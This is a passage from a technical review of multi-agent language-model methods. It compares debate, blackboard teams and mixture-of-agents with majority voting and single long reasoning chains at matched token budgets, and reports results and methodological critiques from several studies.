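On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture scored lower than a single answer from the best model. On MATH, combining six answers from that model also scored slightly lower than a single answer, apparently because the aggregator was weak at mathematics. With the mathematics model as aggregator, the score was 69.80.

Across more than 70 sets of proposers, Li, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with both the quality and the diversity of the proposers' answers, but more strongly with quality. On MATH, a one-standard-deviation increase in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity. Mixing different models usually increases diversity but lowers quality.

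Mixing models did help in a few cases. When a team couldn't know in advance which benchmark a question came from, and so couldn't choose the best model for it, the two best mixtures beat six answers from the best all-round model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. In another test, on MMLU, Li, Lin and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, then added answers from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as good as Qwen2-7B, raised accuracy by around 2 points, but adding a model 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

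Even when mixing models helps, the agents may not need to read one another's work. Ferreira and colleagues compared 80 debating teams, each with three different models, with votes over nine independent answers from the same models. Debate scored an average of 1.04 points lower (95 percent interval, 0.52 to 1.61). They concluded that voting already captured the full benefit of mixing models. However, five-agent teams with four models did about as well as the corresponding votes, and all the models tested were small.

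Less correlated errors do not guarantee a more accurate vote either. In an exploratory test on 250 questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation between the models' right and wrong answers fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

Giving the same model different roles is a cheaper way to seek variety, and LbMAS does this too. Ferreira and colleagues tried it with unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Debates with three nearly identical personas scored 4.2 to 7.3 points lower than debates without personas on GSM8K, MMLU and a commonsense test. The most varied personas lowered scores less, perhaps because their errors were less correlated. LbMAS uses subject experts, which may hurt accuracy less, but Han and Zhang did not test whether those roles help.

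### Three conditions under which communication can pay

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests three situations in which a team could gain from communication: when evidence is split among the agents, when there is an outside check on answers, and when the agents' errors are less correlated. He presents these as possibilities rather than established effects.

When agents hold different parts of the evidence, reading each other's messages can give them facts they lack, as with the three coin tosses. But the agents must post the right facts and combine them correctly. If an answer depends on ten private facts and each independently has a 90 percent chance of reaching the board, all ten get there only 35 percent of the time. A single model that can read all the evidence at once avoids this problem, so the case for a team is strongest when no single model can read it all at once.

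An outside check, such as a program that runs code or tests an answer, can block harmful changes. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of changes from wrong to right and 10 percent of changes from right to wrong. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the check reduces a to 0.27 and b to 0.01, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.96. A group that starts at 85 percent accuracy then rises to 88 percent in one round instead of falling to 81 percent. The critic in LbMAS is another language model that reads the same board and may share the other agents' misconceptions, so it doesn't count as an outside check. A fair baseline gives the single model the same check, since it could also use it to discard wrong answers.

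When agents' errors are less correlated, at least one agent is more likely to have the right answer. If most agents have it, a majority vote will select it without any communication. A shared blackboard is worth its extra cost on questions where only a minority is right, and only if the other agents can recognize the right answer when they read it.

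## Teams that share answers against votes over independent answers

Most experiments that compare a team with a vote use debate rather than a blackboard. In both designs, agents read what other agents wrote and may change their answers in response. But a standard debate has no control unit, special roles or cleaner. Every agent takes part in every round, and a vote over the last answers decides the final one. Some experiments instead test mixture-of-agents, often with several layers of models that read and combine earlier answers. Results from debate and mixture-of-agents apply to blackboards only by analogy.

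Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023. They reported gains over a single GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. In 2024, two groups questioned such gains. Wang and colleagues found that one agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method. Smit and colleagues compared debate with baselines that sample a model several times. Debate was ahead in only 21 percent of the comparisons, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count of their results.

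### A vote over the debaters' own first answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates among five identical agents with a vote over the same agents' first answers. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven tasks: plain arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU medicine questions, MMLU formal logic questions, choosing the ending of a short passage, common-sense questions, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

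Over all 14 pairs, a single run averaged 67.0 percent, debate 71.5 and the vote 74.7. Debate therefore did better than one agent but worse than a vote over the agents' initial answers. The table splits these averages by task type.

| Method | Arithmetic and GSM8K (4 pairs) | Other tasks (10 pairs) | All 14 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 78.9 | 62.3 | 67.0 |
| Vote over five first answers | 92.3 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
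| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 81.5 | 67.5 | 71.5 |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 78.3 | 65.3 | 69.1 |

Debate's deficit after two rounds comes entirely from arithmetic. On the other tasks, debate and voting were level, and debate was ahead in six of the ten pairs. The largest loss was Qwen's on plain arithmetic, where a vote over the agents' first answers scored 99 percent and the same agents scored 76 percent after two rounds. Arithmetic errors are largely random, so voting works well as long as the agents have not read one another's work. When the two methods tie, voting is still preferable because it needs only the first round of the debate.

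With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, two rounds of debate also did no better than a vote. The vote scored 94.3 percent on GSM8K and 86.7 percent on passage endings, and debate scored 94.0 and 86.3 percent.

Choi and colleagues explain the missing gain with a model of belief. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, each also right with probability 0.6, and adds 1 to the weight of the answer each one recommends. On average, it adds 3 to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one. The weights become 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. Individual debates may drift toward or away from the truth, but the expected belief does not change, which makes it a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

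In this model an agent counts answers and never judges the reasoning behind them. A variant of the experiment shows how much such judgment could help. The program used the answer key to make every agent keep a correct answer once it had given one. After five rounds Qwen averaged 82.9 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for the vote. Choi and colleagues also tried making agents keep or adopt the majority's answer, without using the answer key. This did better than ordinary debate but reached only 76.3 percent.

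### Larger votes and solitary revision

Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three agents over three rounds, which produces nine answers in nine calls, with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows the average accuracy of 23 open models on 100 questions per task.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
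| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It had no measurable advantage over the vote on three tasks and scored 2.3 points lower on common sense. Both methods wrote about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because its agents had to read the transcript. A vote over roughly 30 answers would have used the same total.

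Agents in a debate reconsider the question and also read other agents' messages. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested the effects of these separately. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read shortened explanations from the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read explanations that agents had written for unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from five difficult MMLU subjects and from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers.

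| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated explanations | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
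| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows and used between a third and a half of the tokens that debate did. Debate was significantly worse than the better of the two controls in the four rows for Qwen and Ministral, but the differences for Llama could be due to chance. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, explanations of other problems helped more than relevant ones, though Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the explanations of other problems may have demonstrated useful arithmetic.

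Reading one another's responses hurt Ministral's agents badly on GSM-Hard. Agents that had a right answer dropped it 70 percent of the time after reading the others. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53 percent of the problems, but the team's vote was right on only 21 percent. Even when Qwen's agents read two explanations instead of nine, they adopted the most common answer nearly as often, and their accuracy still did not exceed that of self-correction.

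Qwen's score on GSM-Hard rose suspiciously far, from 25.6 percent with one answer to 61.0 percent with revising alone and voting. Replies were limited to 350 tokens, so many first answers may have been incomplete or in the wrong format. The comparison between debate and self-correction is still fair, because both started the same way.

### A debate with its tokens counted

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied his own PACE rules for matching budgets to 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated for three rounds, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question. For the baseline, he drew 16 independent answers to each question, measured the accuracy of votes over 1 to 16 of them, and fitted a curve of accuracy against tokens.

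Debate scored 56.7 percent and voting over independent answers scored 58.1. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 in favor of debate, so the two may be equally good, but a large advantage for debate is unlikely. Voting over the full pool of answers used only 13,982 tokens, fewer than the debate. When the pool was later extended to 24 answers so that voting could use as many tokens as the debate, debate's estimated deficit grew from 1.5 points to 2.6.

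He also ran a debate in which every message came from a discussion of a different question. It scored 55.0 percent, so relevant messages raised the score by only 1.7 points over irrelevant ones. A vote over the first answers alone came within 0.8 points of the full debate and used 78 percent fewer tokens.

A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting (interval 2.8 to 11.8). It used about as many tokens as the vote over 16 answers.

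Debate also made agreement less informative. All five debaters ended on the same wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions, while five independent answers were unanimously wrong for 2.4 percent, so trusting a unanimous answer would have misled someone about seven times as often after debate. Han and Zhang observed that the agents in LbMAS usually reached a consensus, but consensus is weak evidence that an answer is right when the agents have read one another's messages.

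### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected published results for 516 team configurations from nine studies, including those of Choi and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Smit and colleagues. Five of the studies report both a single pass and a vote or other sampled baseline. In these five, teams beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappear against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of the 53 leads over the single pass were larger than about two standard errors, so most were doubtful from the start.

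Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to beat the baseline 74 percent of the time. Teams scored lower on average in each of the eight studies that had such a baseline. In the ninth study, which plotted accuracy against computing time, teams scored 2.0 points higher.

These averages describe the nine studies, not teams in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies deliberately, and six of them are skeptical audits of earlier claims. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the average deficit falls from 4.2 points to 2.9. The sample also contains many poor teams, since the teams scored on average 3.2 points below even a single pass.

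The deficit also differed by type of baseline, at 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 against baselines with a matched resource. The second figure comes from only two studies, so their models and tasks may explain the difference. Even so, the 4.2-point deficit may not be typical of the effect of communication at equal budgets.

### Results that favor teams

The ninth study, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), is the best evidence on the other side. It tested Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two models in LbMAS, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. It varied the number of samples in the vote, the number of agents and rounds in the debate, and the number of models and layers in the mixture-of-agents. In the mixture, five copies of the model answered the question. Five more read those answers and wrote improved ones, another five did the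 same with the improved answers, and a final call combined the last five answers.

A single chain of thought scored 64.3 percent. The best vote, over ten samples, scored 68.7 percent, the best debate 70.0 and the best mixture 71.4. At comparable computing budgets, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and the mixture beat voting by 2.7. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, while the mixture was still improving at the largest budget, which was about twenty times the compute of one chain.

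Wunderlich and colleagues measured cost as estimated running time on their hardware, which helps to explain the result. Under their formulas, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, so reading the other agents' answers adds little time. The next table shows how many independent samples would equal the cost of their two best teams under different measures, assuming 200 prompt tokens and 500 completion tokens per sample and 500 tokens per message.

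| Team | Calls | Samples with equal running time | Samples with equal price (completion tokens weighted by five) | Samples with equal total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, four agents and two rounds | 8 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Mixture, five models and four layers | 16 | 20 | 26 | 55 |

The mixture had more than five times the total token budget of the ten-sample vote, but its lead could still hold at equal budgets. If voting really stops improving at ten samples, the 45 extra samples that the larger budget allows would add nothing, and communication would be the better use of those tokens. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), which defends a form of debate with pruning, also contains signs of such a limit. In one set-up on GPQA-Diamond, a vote scored 62.7 percent with five samples and 59.8 percent with twelve, though with uncertainties of two to three points.

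In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a vote over three answers with a debate between two agents and a moderator. Each method could write at most 960 tokens per question. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several passages.

| Task and model | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
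|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral-3-8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Averaged over all four rows, debate scores 4 points below voting. Hu and colleagues write that debate slightly beats voting on average, which is true of MuSiQue, where it leads by 0.7 points. One of debate's two wins is over a broken baseline, since Ministral's vote on GSM8K scored 16 points below a single answer. On MuSiQue, debate also used much more of its token allowance, typically 422 to 518 tokens compared with 26 to 117 for the vote.

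Hu and colleagues' breakdown by question is more informative than the averages. On the 74 MuSiQue questions where Llama's three answers all differed, debate raised accuracy from 16 to 35 percent. On the other 226, it lowered accuracy slightly. The pattern was the same but weaker with Ministral. They then tried a rule that starts a debate only when all three answers differ and otherwise keeps the vote. It beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though both intervals include zero. When all three answers differ, there is no majority, so a few more samples might also have helped, but they did not test that.

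Training may make debate more useful. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge conflicting solutions. The model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, the program put two of them into a new prompt, and the model received a reward if its next answer was correct. Five copies of the trained model then answered competition problems, read one another's solutions once and answered again. The comparison models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

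| Base model | Debate minus vote over first answers, ordinary training | The same difference after self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +4.9 |

These results fit an extension of the martingale model in which an agent also weighs the arguments it reads. If that judgment favors the truth, the agent's expected belief in it rises. The gain over the first answers doesn't show that debate is better at equal cost, because the debate made ten calls and the vote five. With the trained 8B model, votes over 32 answers (four on the MATH problems) averaged 65.0 percent, and debate averaged 61.6 percent. On short problems with long solutions, five agents who read one another's answers once use almost as many total tokens as 30 independent answers. The larger vote is therefore a reasonable match for debate in tokens, though not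 in price.

### Teams that another model designs

Some researchers let a model design the team. Ke and colleagues built two such systems, MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, which assemble a team from parts such as chain of thought, self-consistency and debate. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, their method was 8.9 points ahead of their own baselines when they introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

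Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) retested both systems and four others in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, a project led by Ke himself. They compared every team with a vote over five chains of thought, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model on graduate science questions, very hard mathematics, software repairs and web research. The vote usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the designed teams had redundant roles or were little more than elaborate versions of self-consistency.

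The one clear exception was on the mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, where teams running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially better than the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that only an already capable model can make use of a complicated team. The comparison is also biased toward the vote because, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the vote's scores are the highest of several entries, so the teams' true deficit is probably smaller than it appears.

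A team that people designed did better, beating the vote with most models but not with GPT-4o. On a synthetic task about investors and share prices, one agent interpreted the question, a second looked up prices in long tables, and a third did the calculations. An ordinary program ran the steps and picked the winning investor. Part of the team's advantage may have come from this program, which the vote did not have.

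### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. In Wunderlich and colleagues' study, mixture-of-agents led by 2.7 points, or 27 questions out of 1,000. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. They also picked the best of many configurations on the same questions they used for the reported scores, which favors methods with more settings to vary. But mixtures with similar settings also did well, and the pattern partly recurred on BBH and with a smaller model.

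Experimenters can also easily handicap debate by accident, by leaving agents too little room to read or write. Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 1.8 points behind voting, but the two were level after they fixed overlong transcripts that had left some models no room to answer. Hu and colleagues gave debaters 192 tokens for an opening answer and 128 for a rebuttal, which is little room for a word problem and may be why Llama fell from 83 to 61 percent on GSM8K. Agents in *The Cost of Consensus* saw at most 140 tokens of each explanation. Part of the harm that these two studies measured may come from the short limits rather than from reading other agents' answers.

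The choice of model also affects which method does better, but model size alone doesn't decide it. On MMLU-Pro, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting with Llama-3.1-8B in one study and 2.7 points above it with Llama-3.1-70B in the other. This fits the idea that the model combining the answers must be good enough to recognize a sound argument, which the self-debate training and GPT-5's gains on hard mathematics also suggest. But the two mixtures had different numbers of layers, and Wunderlich and colleagues measured cost in time, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured it in tokens, so model size is only one of at least three differences between the studies.

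Finally, the tasks differ. Debate trailed voting by the widest margin in arithmetic, where errors are scattered. The positive results on MuSiQue and Humanity's Last Exam come from questions on which the first answers all differ or are mostly wrong. Those are also the questions on which a blackboard is most likely to beat a vote.

### From debates to blackboards

The need for a stronger baseline is the point that applies most directly to blackboards, because it does not depend on how the team communicates. With Llama-3.1-70B, a vote over ten chains gained 4.4 points over a single chain on MMLU-Pro. Han and Zhang's LbMAS team, running only on Llama, gained an average of 2.8 points over a single chain across six benchmarks. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but voting alone can produce a gain of that size.

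Extra computation also helps most on hard questions, with or without a team. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted questions by how often a single chain solved them. Averaged over all methods, the largest budgets added 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 on hard ones. LbMAS gained most on GPQA-Diamond, its hardest benchmark, but this pattern isn't evidence that the blackboard caused the gain.

It is less certain that the results on agents reading each other's answers apply to LbMAS. LbMAS has one disadvantage compared with debate, which is that its agents do not begin with independent answers. It may also have two advantages. Its cleaner keeps the record short, which should reduce overflow, and its control unit could call in more agents only when the first ones disagree, much like the rule that Hu and colleagues tried.

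Evidence on roles is mixed. Choi and colleagues gave their Qwen agents professions. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2 percent after two rounds of debate and 82.4 percent by voting on its first answers. On GSM8K, a team with a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3 percent after debate and 93.7 percent by voting. Another of their designs, in which one central agent merged all answers in every round, averaged 63.2 percent over the 14 pairs, below a single run. The decider in LbMAS, by contrast, did about as well as a vote.

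The GPQA-Diamond result from He and colleagues, who used a simpler blackboard team, agrees with most of the debate results. No published experiment appears to have compared, at the same cost, a vote over chains of thought with a blackboard that has a control unit, fixed roles and a cleaner.

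## One long chain of reasoning against a team with the same thinking budget

A single model can use a team's whole thinking budget on one long chain of reasoning instead of voting over several answers. Tran and Kiela compared such a chain with five kinds of team, limiting both sides to the same number of thinking tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried to get a longer chain by prompting for more thinking, but his model had no thinking mode, and the prompt made it use slightly fewer tokens.

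Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on multi-hop questions, which require connecting several facts. Some came from the FRAMES benchmark, and 1,175 were MuSiQue questions that need four facts each. The published prompts contain the question but no source passages, so the models apparently had to recall the facts from training. No team had tools or a blackboard, so the results apply to blackboards only by analogy.

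### How the teams divided the budget

The single model could spend the whole budget, B, in one call. The teams divided it as follows:

- In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into k steps. Each step goes to an agent with B/k thinking tokens, which reads the question, the plan and all earlier results.
- In the subtask team, a planner writes independent subtasks, and agents with equal shares of B work on them in parallel.
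- In the role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each get a quarter of B.
- In the debate, two agents answer separately, then each criticizes the other's answer and writes a better one. The budget is split evenly.
- In the ensemble, several agents with equal shares answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, another model call produces the final answer from the agents' work. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, each agent in a four-step sequential team can use only 250 for thinking. This design is the most like a blackboard, because every agent reads all earlier results, but its agents run in a fixed order. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies it as a single line of reasoning instead of a team.

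Prompts and messages do not count toward the thinking budget, so a team can use many more total tokens than the single model, and its agents can do some of their reasoning in the messages.

### Accuracy at each budget

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking budget | Single model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
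| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single model has the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up. Its lead over the best team is 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000. The 0.3-point lead depends on DeepSeek's results on MuSiQue, where the single model scored 41.7 percent and the role team 35.4 percent. The role team was 0.5 points ahead on average across the other seven combinations of model and benchmark.

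Tran and Kiela give a 95 percent interval for each score, but many of the intervals are too narrow. For Qwen on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the single model's interval is 26.0 to 27.1 percent, while the usual formula for 1,175 questions gives about 23.5 to 28.5 percent. One debate score lies outside its reported interval.

The question-by-question counts are more reliable. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone solved 124 questions that its sequential team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single model missed. The net difference of 52 is 3.7 standard errors. Qwen's counts were 96 and 60, a difference of 2.9 standard errors. The sequential team's deficit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the limit on thinking narrowed the gap. The single model led by 0.2 or 0.3 points in four of five Gemini versions, and by 3.9 in the fifth, Gemini 2 Flash.

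### Where the teams led

At 100 tokens, debate beat the single model by 8 points on average. The lead was 13.8 points for the Gemini models and 2.2 for Qwen and DeepSeek.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the budgets were probably not equal. The model's smallest allowed thinking budget is 128 tokens, according to Google's documentation. A debate that splits its budget among four calls gives each call 25 tokens when the total is 100 and 125 when it is 500, both below the minimum. On MuSiQue, the reported thinking was 310 tokens for the debate at both budgets and 84 for the single model at a budget of 100. Google's service probably raised every small request to the same minimum, which gave the debate nearly four times as much thinking as the single model at the 100-token budget. But Gemini 2.5 Flash has no such minimum, and debate still raised its score on FRAMES from 33.3 to 44.5 percent.

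Tran and Kiela give little weight to the smallest budget, 100 tokens, because it leaves almost no room for reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis includes all six budgets, and debate scores 0.2 points above the single model on average. Without the 100-token budget, debate scores 1.4 points below it.

Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the single model on MuSiQue at every larger budget, by 3.0 to 5.1 points. At 1,000 tokens, debate scored 44.4 percent and the single model 41.3, although debate reported fewer thinking tokens (661 against 816). These results are the experiment's best evidence for a team. They fit the idea that a model must be strong to benefit from reading other answers, but on FRAMES at 1,000 tokens, debate with the same model scored 63.8 percent, below the single model's 68.0.

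### Tokens requested and tokens used

The budget of 10,000 tokens is an upper limit, and the single models stopped far below it. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens used under that limit, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Model and benchmark | Single model | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FRAMES | 1,307 (26.3%) | 4,850 (27.1%) | 4,061 (24.0%) |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 1,462 (27.1%) | 5,785 (24.2%) | 4,465 (24.4%) |
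| DeepSeek, FRAMES | 960 (45.6%) | 2,627 (45.0%) | 2,496 (44.4%) |
| DeepSeek, MuSiQue | 724 (41.7%) | 2,799 (35.4%) | 2,506 (36.0%) |

The teams used 2.6 to 4 times as many thinking tokens as the single model, because a team makes several calls and their tokens add up even though each call stops early. The near tie in average accuracy at the 10,000-token budget therefore compares unequal token use. In three of these four rows, the single model was more accurate than both teams while using far fewer thinking tokens. It is unknown how accurate a single model would be if it used 5,000 tokens. To use that many, it might need to answer several times, since it stops early when it answers only once.

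Gemini's thinking-token use is harder to measure. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking averaged 1,687 tokens per MuSiQue question, but the visible thinking averaged only about 359. The visible text was almost as long at a limit of 1,000, so Tran and Kiela concluded that the reported counts were inflated. Google's documentation suggests a simpler explanation. The visible text is a summary of the model's thinking, while the budget, the reported count and the bill all refer to the full version, so the summary can stay the same length while the thinking grows. Google also describes the budget as guidance that a model may exceed or fall short of. For its Gemini 3 models, it recommends settings such as "low" and "high" instead of a token budget, which makes an exact repeat of this test difficult.

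Tran and Kiela tried to make the single model think longer by prompting it to identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations and choose one before answering. The teams received no such instructions. On MuSiQue, the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash above every team at every budget. At 1,000 tokens, it scored 35.4 percent with the new prompt and 33.1 with the ordinary one, while the best team scored 32.8. But the prompt lowered Qwen's score on MuSiQue at most budgets, and it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on FRAMES at 500 tokens from 60.0 to 45.0 percent. The prompt changes how the model approaches a question as well as how long it thinks, so these results don't isolate the effect of longer thinking.

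Tran and Kiela also checked whether the models had memorized MuSiQue questions. They made small wording changes, such as "established" for "founded", and separately had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each question completely. The small changes lowered the single models' scores slightly, while the full rewrites raised them. Gemini's score, for example, rose from 33.1 to 35.8 percent at 1,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela see this as a sign of memorization, but a model that relied on memorized wording should do worse after a full rewrite. The rewrites may have made awkward questions clearer. The single model stayed ahead of the sequential team by 2.5 to 6.0 points in all eight comparisons on reworded questions.

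Each tested model also judged its own answers against the reference, which makes scores hard to compare between models, though the single model and the team in each comparison had the same judge.

### Damaged reasoning

Tran and Kiela predicted that a team can catch up when a single model makes poor use of its context. To test this, they let Qwen think for up to 1,000 tokens on each MuSiQue question, damaged the text of its thinking, and had it answer from the damaged version. They left the question intact and damaged the thinking by deleting words, masking them, replacing tokens with random ones, or inserting irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Each cell gives the single model's accuracy, then the sequential team's. Without damage, these were 26.0 and 22.9 percent.

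| Damage | 30 percent, or 10 sentences | 50 percent, or 20 sentences | 70 percent, or 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 24.5 / 22.1 | 21.6 / 21.9 | 22.9 / 21.5 |
| Masking | 23.4 / 22.1 | 22.3 / 22.3 | 22.0 / 23.1 |
| Random replacement | 24.3 / 21.7 | 23.1 / 22.0 | 20.0 / 22.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 25.7 / 22.8 | 25.4 / 23.2 | 25.6 / 23.3 |

The sequential team overtook the single model when masking or replacement reached 70 percent. It never did so with irrelevant sentences, and with deletion it led by only 0.3 points at 50 percent and lost that lead at 70. The team's score hardly changed under any kind of damage, so it moved ahead only because the single model's score fell. The team's score may have held steady partly because each agent writes its result after the damage, so later agents can read that intact text.

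The team overtook the single model by only 13 questions with masking and 29 with replacement, or about 0.6 and 1.5 standard errors if the scores are independent. With 70 percent of its thinking replaced, the single model scored 20.0 percent, the same as with a budget of 100 tokens, so most of its correct answers did not depend on a long chain of reasoning.

The experiment shows only that a team may cope better when something corrupts the reasoning itself, which rarely happens in normal use. It also doesn't test source material that is too long or confusing for one model, the situation that would most favor a blackboard.

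### How the two methods fail

Tran and Kiela compared the single model's thinking with the sequential team's, using the question-by-question results at 1,000 tokens. On questions that only Gemini's team solved, the correct answer appeared in the team's thinking 41.7 percent of the time and in the single model's 12.5 percent. The single model had usually considered too few possibilities. On questions that only the single model solved, the figures were 18.6 percent for the team and 42.7 percent for the single model. In those cases the single model stayed close to the wording of the question, while the team drifted to people and places that did not meet the question's conditions.

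Gemini's team found the right answer but did not give it as its final answer on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model solved. The same happened to the single model on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team solved.

Gemini's team considered about ten people, places or other entities per question, and the single model about five. The team considered almost the same number whether its answer was right or wrong, so exploring more did not by itself make a right answer more likely. The team may have considered more entities because its visible thinking was about twice as long as the single model's. With Qwen, where the team's and the single model's visible thinking were similar in length, the team considered only about one more entity.

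Both methods failed on 61 percent of the questions with Gemini and 69 percent with Qwen. The correct answer hardly ever appeared in either method's thinking on those questions.

### When reading takes room from thinking

Tran and Kiela did not count what agents read. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, instead gave each agent one limit, W, for reading and thinking together. If the question takes q tokens, fixed instructions take c and each of n agents reads a message of m tokens from every other agent, the room left for thinking is

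g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m.

With W = 2,000, q = 150, c = 50 and m = 300, an agent working alone has 1,800 tokens for thinking. In a team of five it has 600, and in a team of seven it has none. Losing tokens matters most when the limit is near the length of a typical solution. In tests of single models, accuracy was close to zero when the limit cut solutions off, rose steeply around the length that a solution needs, and then leveled off.

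Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93 percent of 980 combinations of limit and team size, and debate was significantly better in 0.5 percent. The gap was largest under tight limits and nearly disappeared under loose ones. Agents in these debates read only the latest round of messages, so a blackboard that keeps every message would leave even less room within the limit.

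Current models accept very long prompts, so a tight context limit like this is usually chosen to limit spending. Wunderlich and colleagues, who found that teams did better than voting, gave each agent its own context instead of making messages and reasoning share the same limited space.

### One model playing every role

A single model can also follow a team's procedure. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a program runs the whole procedure as one conversation. It adds the planner's instructions, lets the model reply, then does the same for each later role. Treating the roles as separate agents doesn't change the model's reply if the model, the instructions and the visible text are the same.

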